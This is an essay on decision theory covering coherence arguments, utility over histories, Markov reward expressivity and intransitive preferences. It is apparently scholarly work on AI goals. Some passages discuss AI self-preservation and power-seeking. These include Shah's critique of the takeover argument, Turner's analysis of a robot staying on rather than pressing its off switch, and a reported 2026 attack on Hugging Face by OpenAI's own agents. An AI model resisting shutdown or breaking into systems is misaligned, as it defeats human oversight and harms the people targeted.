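Suppose the coin favours Abigail. Benjamin can point out that his mother must now choose between giving Abigail the treat and tossing again, and that she has already said she prefers tossing. If she cares only about who gets the treat, she should toss again every time and never hand it over. The mother in Machina's example replies that Benjamin has had his chance.

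We can represent her by including the toss in the history. Let U be 1 if she tosses once and obeys the coin, and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, tossing is worth 1 and giving the treat away without a toss is worth 0. Once the coin has landed, obeying it is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 0. Tossing is now one of her actions and the result is one of her observations, so her policy no longer involves randomising.

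This solution does not work if the history does not record the random event. Suppose a hidden random number generator makes our robot twitch or keep still with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the robot's observations never vary. There are 1,024 equally likely histories, and the expected utility of twitching at random is the average of their utilities. This average equals the highest utility only if all 1,024 utilities are equal. So random twitching maximises a utility function only if every other behaviour, such as keeping still throughout, maximises it too.

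### Money pumps and fixed outcomes

Coherence arguments are meant to show that agents who do not maximise expected utility will lose things they value. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes this, mainly because of doubts about completeness. The best-known coherence argument is the money pump for cyclic preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. You then offer to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and after that the onion with mushroom. He accepts both offers because he prefers each new slice to the one he is giving up. He ends up with mushroom again and has one penny less.

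Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because some other strategy would have been strictly better. An agent can lose in the same way by trading at inconsistent rates. Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. As long as she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

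If the pizza eater cares about histories, he may have lost nothing. He may prefer paying a penny to go round the circle to keeping his slice. The function U for his policy implies this preference, since it gives the circular history utility 1 and every history in which he refuses a swap utility 0. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the more ordinary example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. He ends up where he started with less money, as the victim of a money pump does, but he wanted to spend a while in Paris and then come home.

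To show that the pizza eater has lost something, we have to assume that the mushroom slice is the same outcome before and after the swaps, that he would rather keep the penny, and that he attaches no value to the swaps themselves. We have to make these assumptions before the trading starts, because if we wait to see what he does, we can always describe the outcomes so that he gets what he wanted.

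Yudkowsky makes the corresponding assumption openly in another example. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Leaving aside options too large for his budget, he must fund everything that costs less than some price per life, such as $500,000, and reject everything that costs more. Otherwise he could save more people by moving money from one use to another. But as Yudkowsky notes, logic alone does not establish that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible.

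Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction against a popular argument about AI. In a comment on Grace's essay, he summarises the argument roughly as follows. People will build superintelligent agents that follow the principles of rationality and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so we can model them as expected-utility maximisers. They will therefore seek whatever is useful for almost any goal, such as resources and their own continued operation, and this will kill us. Shah rejects the last step because we can also model the twitching robot as an expected-utility maximiser, and it doesn't seek resources or its own continued operation.

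Shah concludes that coherence arguments do not by themselves imply goal-directed behaviour. He does not formally define "goal-directed", but he roughly means behaviour we would naturally describe as pursuing a goal, such as gathering resources or working towards the same result in different situations. A robot that always takes the option labelled "A" is not goal-directed in this sense, and neither is the robot that twitches. Shah adds that such a robot could even be intelligent, since it might have an excellent model of how its actions would change the world but never use that model to choose them.

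Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. The danger from AI should be about the same there. But most of the axioms concern lotteries, and without lotteries they require little except transitivity. It would be strange if we could infer from transitivity alone that a machine would take over the world.

In the same comment he agrees that the rest of the argument works if we start by assuming that an agent cares about fairly simple things. He also thinks, on balance, that superintelligent systems will care about things, though in 2021 he found it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model released the year before, did. But he objects to treating an assumption about what people will build as a consequence of a theorem.

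In the comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a critic told Shah that everything counts as an expected-utility maximiser only under a trivial notion of resources and outcomes. Shah replied that this was more or less his point, because the argument needs some assumption that rules out trivial notions. They seem to agree about the mathematics, but the critic regards the sensible notion of outcomes as part of the coherence argument, while Shah wants the argument's defenders to state and justify that notion.

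### Whether incoherence pushes agents to change

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but doubts that this makes coherence irrelevant, because coherence arguments might make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also objects that an agent whose actions look coherent from outside may still have conflicting preferences.

She illustrates this with Assistant-Bot, an imaginary program that shops for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to one that costs $7 and includes morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the ordinary $5 membership gave. Suppose Assistant-Bot was built to want the user to have money and a gym membership, a good one if possible. If it gives these aims different weights in different comparisons, it is wasting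 money that it wants the user to keep. It then has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function for it, such as one on which it enjoys agreeing to offers.

Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car moves, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

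She thinks that agents under this kind of pressure would generally become more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls would more likely become coherent by settling on a price of twelve than by coming to value one exact sequence of purchases. It would then waste less, and so have more effect on whatever it cares about. She admits that these are guesses, and nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Many humans still make Allais's choices, even though humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

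AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists necessary conditions for an agent to reform itself in this way. The agent must notice the inconsistency, expect to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, and be able to change its own preferences. It must also respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, rather than concluding that losing money is good because each exchange was good. Designers who want a useful product might also correct the agent, but they would mostly be fitting its preferences to their own.

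In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Grace distinguished weak goals, which require only some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which involve pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument is about how an agent might move from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that it makes sense, though he did not know how strong the effect would be. His own claim had been that intelligence alone does not imply even weak goals, and the force Grace describes does not apply to a machine without goals.

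Richard Ngo raised a harder problem in the same discussion. If we define an agent's utility function by its behaviour, then every agent has one. Grace refers to internal preferences to avoid this, but when she tries to say what counts as a preference, she asks whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo says he doesn't know what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser, and he doubts that anyone else does. He does not claim that agents with weak goals have no reason to become one.

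Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game, where characters die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about such games, for example that more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that similar theorems would be a great advance if they showed how doctors should ration care by assigning points to patients, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed about rationing but thought that health points would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolic pathways. He thinks that designers of intelligent machines likewise need to understand concepts, instincts and desires, and that talk of utilities makes it easy to overlook this.

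This is the old disagreement between realists and constructivists about utility. Grace's argument requires realism, or something close to it. If an agent's preferences are only a summary of its choices, as constructivists believe, then Assistant-Bot has no hidden preferences that its purchases could frustrate. Her example of the two couples makes it plausible that a system can contain a conflict its behaviour doesn't yet show. But we know that the couples want different things because they are people who could tell us, and Ngo is asking how we would know this about a machine.

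### Utility that depends only on the final state

We could avoid the question of what goes on inside the agent by restricting the utility function. Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states of the world, or "consequentialist preferences", from all others, such as a preference about how one acts now. *Foom & Doom 2* lists consequentialist preferences among the apparent reasons why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling advanced AI.

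An agent may care about both the final result and how it behaves along the way. Suppose a trader values each coin it owns at the end of the day at 1 and each lie it tells at −5. It would refuse to lie for four coins, and someone who looked only at its coins would say it had passed up a gain. The trader maximises expected utility if outcomes are whole histories, which include its lies. But no utility function that depends only on coins fits both this refusal and the trader's usual preference for more coins over fewer.

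John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a toy theorem that shows how restrictive it can be to let utility depend only on final states. In their setting, the agent's current state and action fully determine the next state, and the agent assigns values only to the possible final states. They show that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

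For example, suppose an agent in one of our three cities has one last move, in which it can go to either of the other cities or stay where it is. A policy assigns a destination to each starting city, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Suppose the agent always stays put. It could have left Amsterdam for Bangkok or Cardiff, so if its policy is optimal, Amsterdam must be at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies to Bangkok and Cardiff, so all three cities must have the same value.

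The same thing happens with all six policies whose three destinations are different. Two of these go round in a circle, for example from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff and back to Amsterdam. Under each of the other 21 policies, at least one city is never a destination, so we can give one such city the value 0 and the others 1. If we also require one city to be strictly better than the other two, only three policies remain, each of which always goes to the best city. If outcomes are histories, each of the 27 policies maximises some function U that distinguishes between histories.

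We can apply this reasoning to any number of steps and states. We draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y whenever the policy leads to X from somewhere the agent could have reached Y. For the policy to be optimal, X must be at least as good as Y for each arrow. If every final state can be reached from every other by following arrows, all of them must have equal value. Otherwise, some state B can't be reached from some state A. We then give value 0 to A and every state reachable from it, and value 1 to all the others, including B. No arrow leads from a state of value 0 to one of value 1, so the policy is optimal for values that are not all equal.

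The theorem assumes that the states are coarse. Suppose our agent carries a diary in which it records each city and move. The diary is part of the final state, so arriving in Cardiff from Amsterdam is a different final state from arriving in Cardiff from Bangkok. No two starting cities can lead to the same final state, so the arrows never conflict. We can again assign 1 to the final states in which the diary shows that the agent followed its policy, and 0 to the others. The world often contains records of what happened, so if we say that utility depends on states of the world, we also need to say which features of a state may matter. This is the question about splitting outcomes from the previous section.

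A coarse description also leaves out things sensible agents care about. Machina's mother cares how Abigail came to get the treat. People care about keeping promises and about whether a journey was pleasant, and many would not accept a fortune if they had to cheat to get it. A utility function over final holdings rules out more behaviour than one over histories, but some of that behaviour is reasonable.

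The choice between states and histories also affects whether we should expect agents to seek power. Alex Turner studied instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to find the same means useful. He assigned utilities at random and asked which first actions would most often be optimal. For example, a robot can press its own off switch or leave it alone. If it stays on, it can go to the workshop, the library or the garden. If it switches itself off, it stays where it is. If we draw a utility for each of these four final states independently from the same continuous range, each state is equally likely to be the best. The robot can reach three of them only by staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

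Suppose instead that utility depends on the whole history, including the robot's actions. Whether or not it presses the switch, the robot then issues a command to go to the workshop, the library or the garden, though the command has no effect if the power is off. There are six histories, and the robot presses the switch in three of them. If we draw a utility for each history in the same way as before, pressing the switch is optimal with probability 1/2. With n rooms, staying on is optimal with probability n/(n + 1) if utility depends only on the final state, but still with probability 1/2 if it depends on the whole history.

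So Turner's result supports both sides in part. The robot that switches itself off and the robot that only twitches both have unusual preferences if utility depends only on where the robot ends up, but not if utility may depend on actions in any way. In both cases the probability is for utility functions drawn at random, and nobody builds a machine by drawing its goals at random. To predict what real machines will do, we need to know which utility functions their training makes likely.

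### What training can add

In 2026 a critic of Shah's argument claimed that training would "crush out" strong preferences for circular histories, so it did not matter that such preferences are mathematically possible. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that behaviour with good scores becomes more common, usually scores what happens later, and a system that runs in circles gets worse scores than one that does not. Animals that waste energy are at a similar disadvantage. The critic's example was the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI found its own agents had probably carried out. The critic argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to break in.

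Another participant replied that the argument must give a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes, and must also show that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Training may well provide such a reason. The participant thought there were several, and expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But nobody has proved that they must, and the participant thought this gap was important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

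I would put the critic's point differently

Training that scores outcomes selects against policies that waste whatever the scores measure. The pizza eater's circular trades would not last long if the score counted pennies. But training does not select against a preference about histories that does not lower the score. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a town where two routes are always equally fast, and it always takes the one that begins with a left turn. If its score depends only on the delivery time, nothing in its training will correct this habit. In a town where the left turn leads into traffic, the robot might switch to the faster route or keep turning left, and we can't tell which from its training scores.

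## Utility as a sum of rewards received step by step

In reinforcement learning, scores usually arrive one step at a time, and the agent's goal is to make their total as large as possible. At each step the agent is in one of a fixed list of states and chooses an action, and the two together determine how likely each next state is. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The utility of a history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

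U = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that maximises the expected value of this sum is an expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes are histories.

Researchers call such a reward function Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. This is a severe restriction. With two states and two actions, there are over a million possible histories of ten steps. An unrestricted utility function could give each history its own value, whereas a Markov reward function consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of state and action.

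In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which equates everything we mean by goals and purposes with "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022).

Whether he was right depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If a goal is a single policy that prescribes one action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. We can award one point for each prescribed action, which works here because the process never ends. As with the twitching robot, we learn nothing from this about what the agent wants. Finding rewards that separate good policies from bad ones is harder.

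### Two rooms and two flags

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of a preference that no step-by-step rewards can express. A robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall. On each visit it raises a red or blue flag, which doesn't affect where it goes next. Its owner wants the two rooms to have different colours, but doesn't mind which room gets which. If a policy fixes one colour for each room, there are four policies, and two of them are acceptable.

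Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen. The value of a policy is then K + H, where K depends only on the kitchen's colour and H only on the hall's:

K(colour) = R(kitchen, colour) × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …)

H(colour) = R(hall, colour) × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …).

Writing the kitchen's colour first, we get

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because each side contains K(red), K(blue), H(red) and H(blue) exactly once. If both mixed policies are optimal, with value v, the right-hand side equals 2v. Neither uniform policy can be worth more than v, so each must be worth exactly v, and the uniform policies are optimal too.

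Letting one mixed policy be better than the other doesn't help, because if both were better than both uniform policies, the left-hand side would still be larger than the right. For example, rewarding red in the kitchen and blue in the hall makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or how the robot moves between the rooms wouldn't help either.

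In a less artificial example of theirs, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward function makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

We can test mechanically whether rewards can express such a task. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it, so the owner's requirements are linear inequalities in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues ran this test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were impossible to express, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose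 their goals at random, so we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would run into the problem.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained such a task, but the original theorem is only that some do. An environment with just one state is a counterexample to the restatement, because we can always give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

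### An axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences Markov rewards can represent. They apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over finite histories, which yields a utility function u on histories, and then add a fifth axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, made up of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front of every history in it. The axiom requires that each step t have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

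- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half, so the agent faces a fair coin flip between two futures, one of which begins with an extra step, such as a day of waiting. The agent doesn't care which future the wait comes before, even if it much prefers one future to the other.

In terms of utility, the axiom states that

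u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the step. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A).

The utility of the step, u(t), is its reward. We can apply the equation again to the first step of whatever follows t, and so on, until the whole utility is a discounted sum of rewards. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some rewards and discount factors represent them in this way. The discount factor may vary from step to step, so the formula at the start of this section, with a single γ, is a special case.

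Since γ(t) can't be negative, a first step can't reverse the agent's preference between two futures. The owner of the flag robot wants such a reversal, because the flag in the hall should be a different colour from the one already in the kitchen. This is why Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state counterexample to the fifth axiom. The preferences of a traveller who dislikes visiting the same city two years running also violate it. Wanting variety is not irrational, so the axiom is better understood as a condition on the description of each step than as a requirement of rationality like transitivity. The description must include everything about the past that still matters.

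The theorem shows what we would have to believe about goals to accept the reward hypothesis, but it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the hypothesis one of the field's dogmas. Some of the paper's objections concern the older axioms, since completeness excludes goals with incomparable values and independence excludes Allais's choices.

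### Several aims, caution, and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate require the rewards to rank all policies correctly, not only to make the right policy optimal, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment. They examine three kinds of task and find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks of each kind.

In a multi-objective task, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. Suppose a truck delivers one load of food a day to either of two villages, and γ is 0.9, so its discounted deliveries add up to 10. Always serving the first village gives the two villages totals of 10 and 0, and always serving the second gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin each morning to choose the village gives each an expected total of 5. If we judge a policy by the village that does worse, tossing the coin is best. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward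 function can reproduce this ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. But no weighted sum can make tossing the coin better than both of the other policies, just as no utilities for the two children could make Machina's mother prefer to toss a coin.

Their risk-sensitive tasks involve ordinary caution, such as preferring a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Expected utility can represent this preference if utility is, for example, the square root of the total. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But the square root of a total can't be split into a separate reward for each step. Without discounting, an agent's first coin adds 1 to its utility and its second adds about 0.41, so the reward for a coin depends on how many coins the agent already has. Skalse and Abate show that, when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov reward functions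 that rank all histories the same way can differ only in the scale and zero point of their sums, which rules out taking the square root or the logarithm of the total.

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. If the agent can reach each state by only one route, the state reveals what happened earlier, and the designer can set rewards that fit a curved utility function. They reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the same rewards would fail in other environments.

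A modal task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Suppose a robot has this task in two buildings, and the cellar door locks behind it in only one of them. A penalty for entering the cellar is right in that building but pointless in the other. For any one environment, some reward function ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

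Even a utility function over whole histories doesn't help here. A robot that enters the cellar and stays there produces the same history in both buildings, although it could get back out in only one of them. To tell the two cases apart, an outcome would have to include what the robot could have done, just as the outcome in which Maurice stays at home had to include the trip he refused.

### Giving the agent a memory

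We can easily solve the flag robot's problem by letting the state in the hall include the colour of the kitchen's flag and giving a reward of 1 for raising the other colour. Both mixed policies now earn 1 on every visit to the hall, and the uniform policies earn nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the more practical example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. That robot's state needs to record whether a request is outstanding.

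Engineers often keep this record in a reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and changes state when something relevant happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says the machine holds just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves, for a similar device, that an agent needs no other memory to act optimally if it can see the states of both the environment and the device.

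The designer decides how much the state records. Adding ten yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024, and the number of rewards grows with it. If the state records the entire history, no state occurs twice, so we can reward whatever action a policy prescribes at each point, however strangely the policy depends on the past. We can then, once again, find a utility function that fits any policy.

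Another solution is to score the whole history at the end. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn such a score back into rewards for single steps, by rewarding each step t after a history h with the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, every intermediate term cancels and only the utility of the complete history remains. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits scores for whole trajectories by the same subtraction. With these rewards, the reward hypothesis follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone. But each reward may depend on everything that came before, so this is still utility over histories, divided into steps. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such rewards, because that requires a complete memory of the past.

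We could also keep the same states and use more than one reward. In the flag example, one reward could count red flags and another blue flags, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals were above zero. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. But a robot that tosses a coin once to choose between the two uniform policies, and follows that policy forever, also has expected totals above zero. A lottery between two unacceptable policies would therefore be acceptable, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same objection to constraints of this kind in general.

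### Other languages for goals

Recent work mostly compares ways of stating goals instead of asking whether the reward hypothesis is true. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom and obtain a list of rewards in order of priority. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent whose preferences depend on the full history can still evaluate a plan step by step, from what it consumes now and how it values what may follow. Abel and Ho list eleven ways of stating goals, including average reward and computer programs, and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward.

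However, ways of specifying objectives can't all be ranked from least to most expressive. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that reward machines, average reward and temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "until", can each express a task that the other two can't. A few formalisms can express everything the rest can, but they suspect that no practical method could optimise these in general.

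Markov rewards remain the standard choice because efficient algorithms exist for them. A designer whose goal no Markov reward can express exactly can still use the closest Markov reward function, which may be good enough for many purposes. Skalse and Abate left open how much worse the resulting behaviour could be.

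## Intransitive preferences: a utility that compares options in pairs

Like ordinary utility functions, those defined over redescriptions, histories or rewards give each outcome its own number, however finely the outcome is described. For an agent like Emil, whose preferences among three cities form a loop, we can instead leave the cities as they are and assign a number to each pair. This is useful only if such agents exist, which psychologists have debated for more than fifty years.

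### Whether people's preferences go in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles that he expected to produce cycles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Someone who ignores such small differences takes the larger prize whenever two gambles are next to each other in the table. That person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in probability between a and e is too large to ignore, so they prefer e to a.

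Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices roughly followed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with other gambles in between to make the repetition less obvious. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, including one who chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%. Tversky judged the violations of transitivity statistically significant for five students. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

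Tversky selected the students, so these results don't measure how common cycles are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the probabilities, which made the gaps harder to ignore.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive at every moment. They imagine a professor who always prefers the nearer of two meeting places and teaches in three buildings during the week. From the first building, the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. From the second, the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and from the third it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. She therefore chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop,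 and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

They propose a different test. Suppose someone's ranking varies, but it puts a above c 70% of the time and c above e 60% of the time. These occasions must overlap at least 30% of the time, and whenever they do, a is above e. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

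The professor's choices satisfy this exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The student described above chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, but a over e only 15% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, though, this could be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of Tversky's eight students violated them significantly.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, their test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen violations.

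But someone can pass this test without ever having a transitive ranking. Suppose a person's preferences always form a loop, which runs in one direction two thirds of the time and in the other the rest of the time. Their choices would have the same frequencies as the professor's. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out that people who choose by certain random procedures would produce few cycles, so a shortage of cycles doesn't prove that people have transitive preferences and occasionally make mistakes.

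Later studies find more evidence of cycles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with usable data from 90 people. For 27 of them, the evidence strongly favoured a model that violates even the inequality above. Only one of the 27 was among Regenwetter's 18 students. Most of the people with intransitive preferences seemed to weigh differences in probability against differences in prize, rather than ignore small differences as Tversky had supposed.

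Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use decision times to test whether random error explains the cycles. People usually choose slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when error is most likely to reverse a preference. If errors caused the cycles, most cycles should contain a slow choice. But every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles in one of the two datasets they examined, and in 90% of the cycles in the other. This comparison would not rule out the professor, who may decide quickly every day. The researchers argue that their full, stricter method also excludes transitive preferences that vary from trial to trial, but it still assumes that easier choices take less time.

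So a minority of people probably have cyclic preferences about gambles like Tversky's. The experimenters chose these gambles because they expected cycles, so it is much less clear how often people have cyclic preferences about ordinary things.

### A function with two arguments

Let φ(x, y) be positive if the agent prefers x to y, zero if it is indifferent, and negative if it prefers y. Swapping the options only changes the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), a property called skew-symmetry.

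Emil prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Using the cities' initials, let

φ(A, C) = 1, φ(C, B) = 2 and φ(B, A) = 3.

An ordinary utility function is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The three differences around the loop would then be u(A) − u(C), u(C) − u(B) and u(B) − u(A), which add up to zero. Emil's three numbers are all positive, so no ordinary utility function can produce them.

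Transitivity fails more mildly than in a cycle when only indifference is intransitive. *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity* (Koida, 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers a sum of money to the same sum less one dollar, but is indifferent between either sum and a risky gamble. We can represent this person with an ordinary utility function and a threshold, where they prefer one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than the threshold. Strict preferences in Koida's model never form a cycle.

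If the list of options is finite, a two-place function φ can represent any complete preferences. We set φ to 1, 0 or −1 for each pair. It still can't represent Frida's preferences, because she can't compare Amsterdam and Bangkok.

The economist Wayne Shafer extended this in 1974 to a consumer who chooses quantities of goods. His theorem requires that small changes in the quantities never abruptly reverse a preference, and that the consumer likes variety, meaning that if two bundles of goods are each at least as good as a third, any bundle between them is better than the third. A continuous function φ then represents the consumer's preferences. The consumer can still choose what to buy, because any budget allows at least one bundle that is at least as good as every other affordable bundle.

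Tversky proposed a more specific form for φ. The agent compares two options on each dimension, such as price or size, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up:

φ(x, y) = f₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + f₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … .

He proved that with three or more dimensions these preferences are transitive only if every f is linear, in which case φ is again a difference between two utilities. So if a large difference on even one dimension counts more than proportionally, some options will form a cycle.

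### From pairs of cities to pairs of lotteries

In 1982 Peter Fishburn extended the two-place function to lotteries. If L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives outcome xⱼ with probability qⱼ, then

φ(L, M) = the sum of pᵢqⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of outcomes.

This is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. "Bilinear" means that φ takes a probability-weighted average over each lottery separately, as expected utility does for a single lottery.

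Emil's three numbers determine his preferences between all lotteries over the cities, and we can measure these numbers from his choices. He is indifferent between Cardiff and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of Amsterdam and a 1/3 chance of Bangkok, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. This shows that he prefers Cardiff to Bangkok twice as strongly as he prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Similarly, he is indifferent between Amsterdam and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Bangkok, which shows that he prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as he prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. If SSB utility describes him, he must then be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 2/5 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/5 chance of Cardiff.

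Emil also violates independence. He prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, but not if each is mixed equally with Bangkok:

φ(½A + ½B, ½C + ½B) = ¼ [φ(A, C) + φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) + φ(B, B)] = ¼ (1 − 3 − 2 + 0) = −1.

Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, sets out Fishburn's axioms of continuity, symmetry and a weaker substitute for independence. The substitute requires an agent that prefers L to M, and finds L at least as good as N, to prefer L to any mixture of M and N that gives M some chance. Similar conditions apply when L is the worse option and when the agent is indifferent. So if Emil prefers Dublin to both Bangkok and Cardiff, he must also prefer Dublin to a coin toss between those two. The axioms still exclude Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. She is indifferent between the children, so φ is zero for every pair of outcomes,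 and therefore zero between the coin and either child.

An agent can have cyclic preferences between lotteries even if its preferences between outcomes are transitive. Suppose three tickets each pay one of three sums with equal probability. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Someone who always chooses the ticket that is more likely to pay more will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, since the preferred ticket in each pair pays more in 5 of the 9 possible combinations. This person has SSB preferences with φ(x, y) = 1 whenever x is the larger sum.

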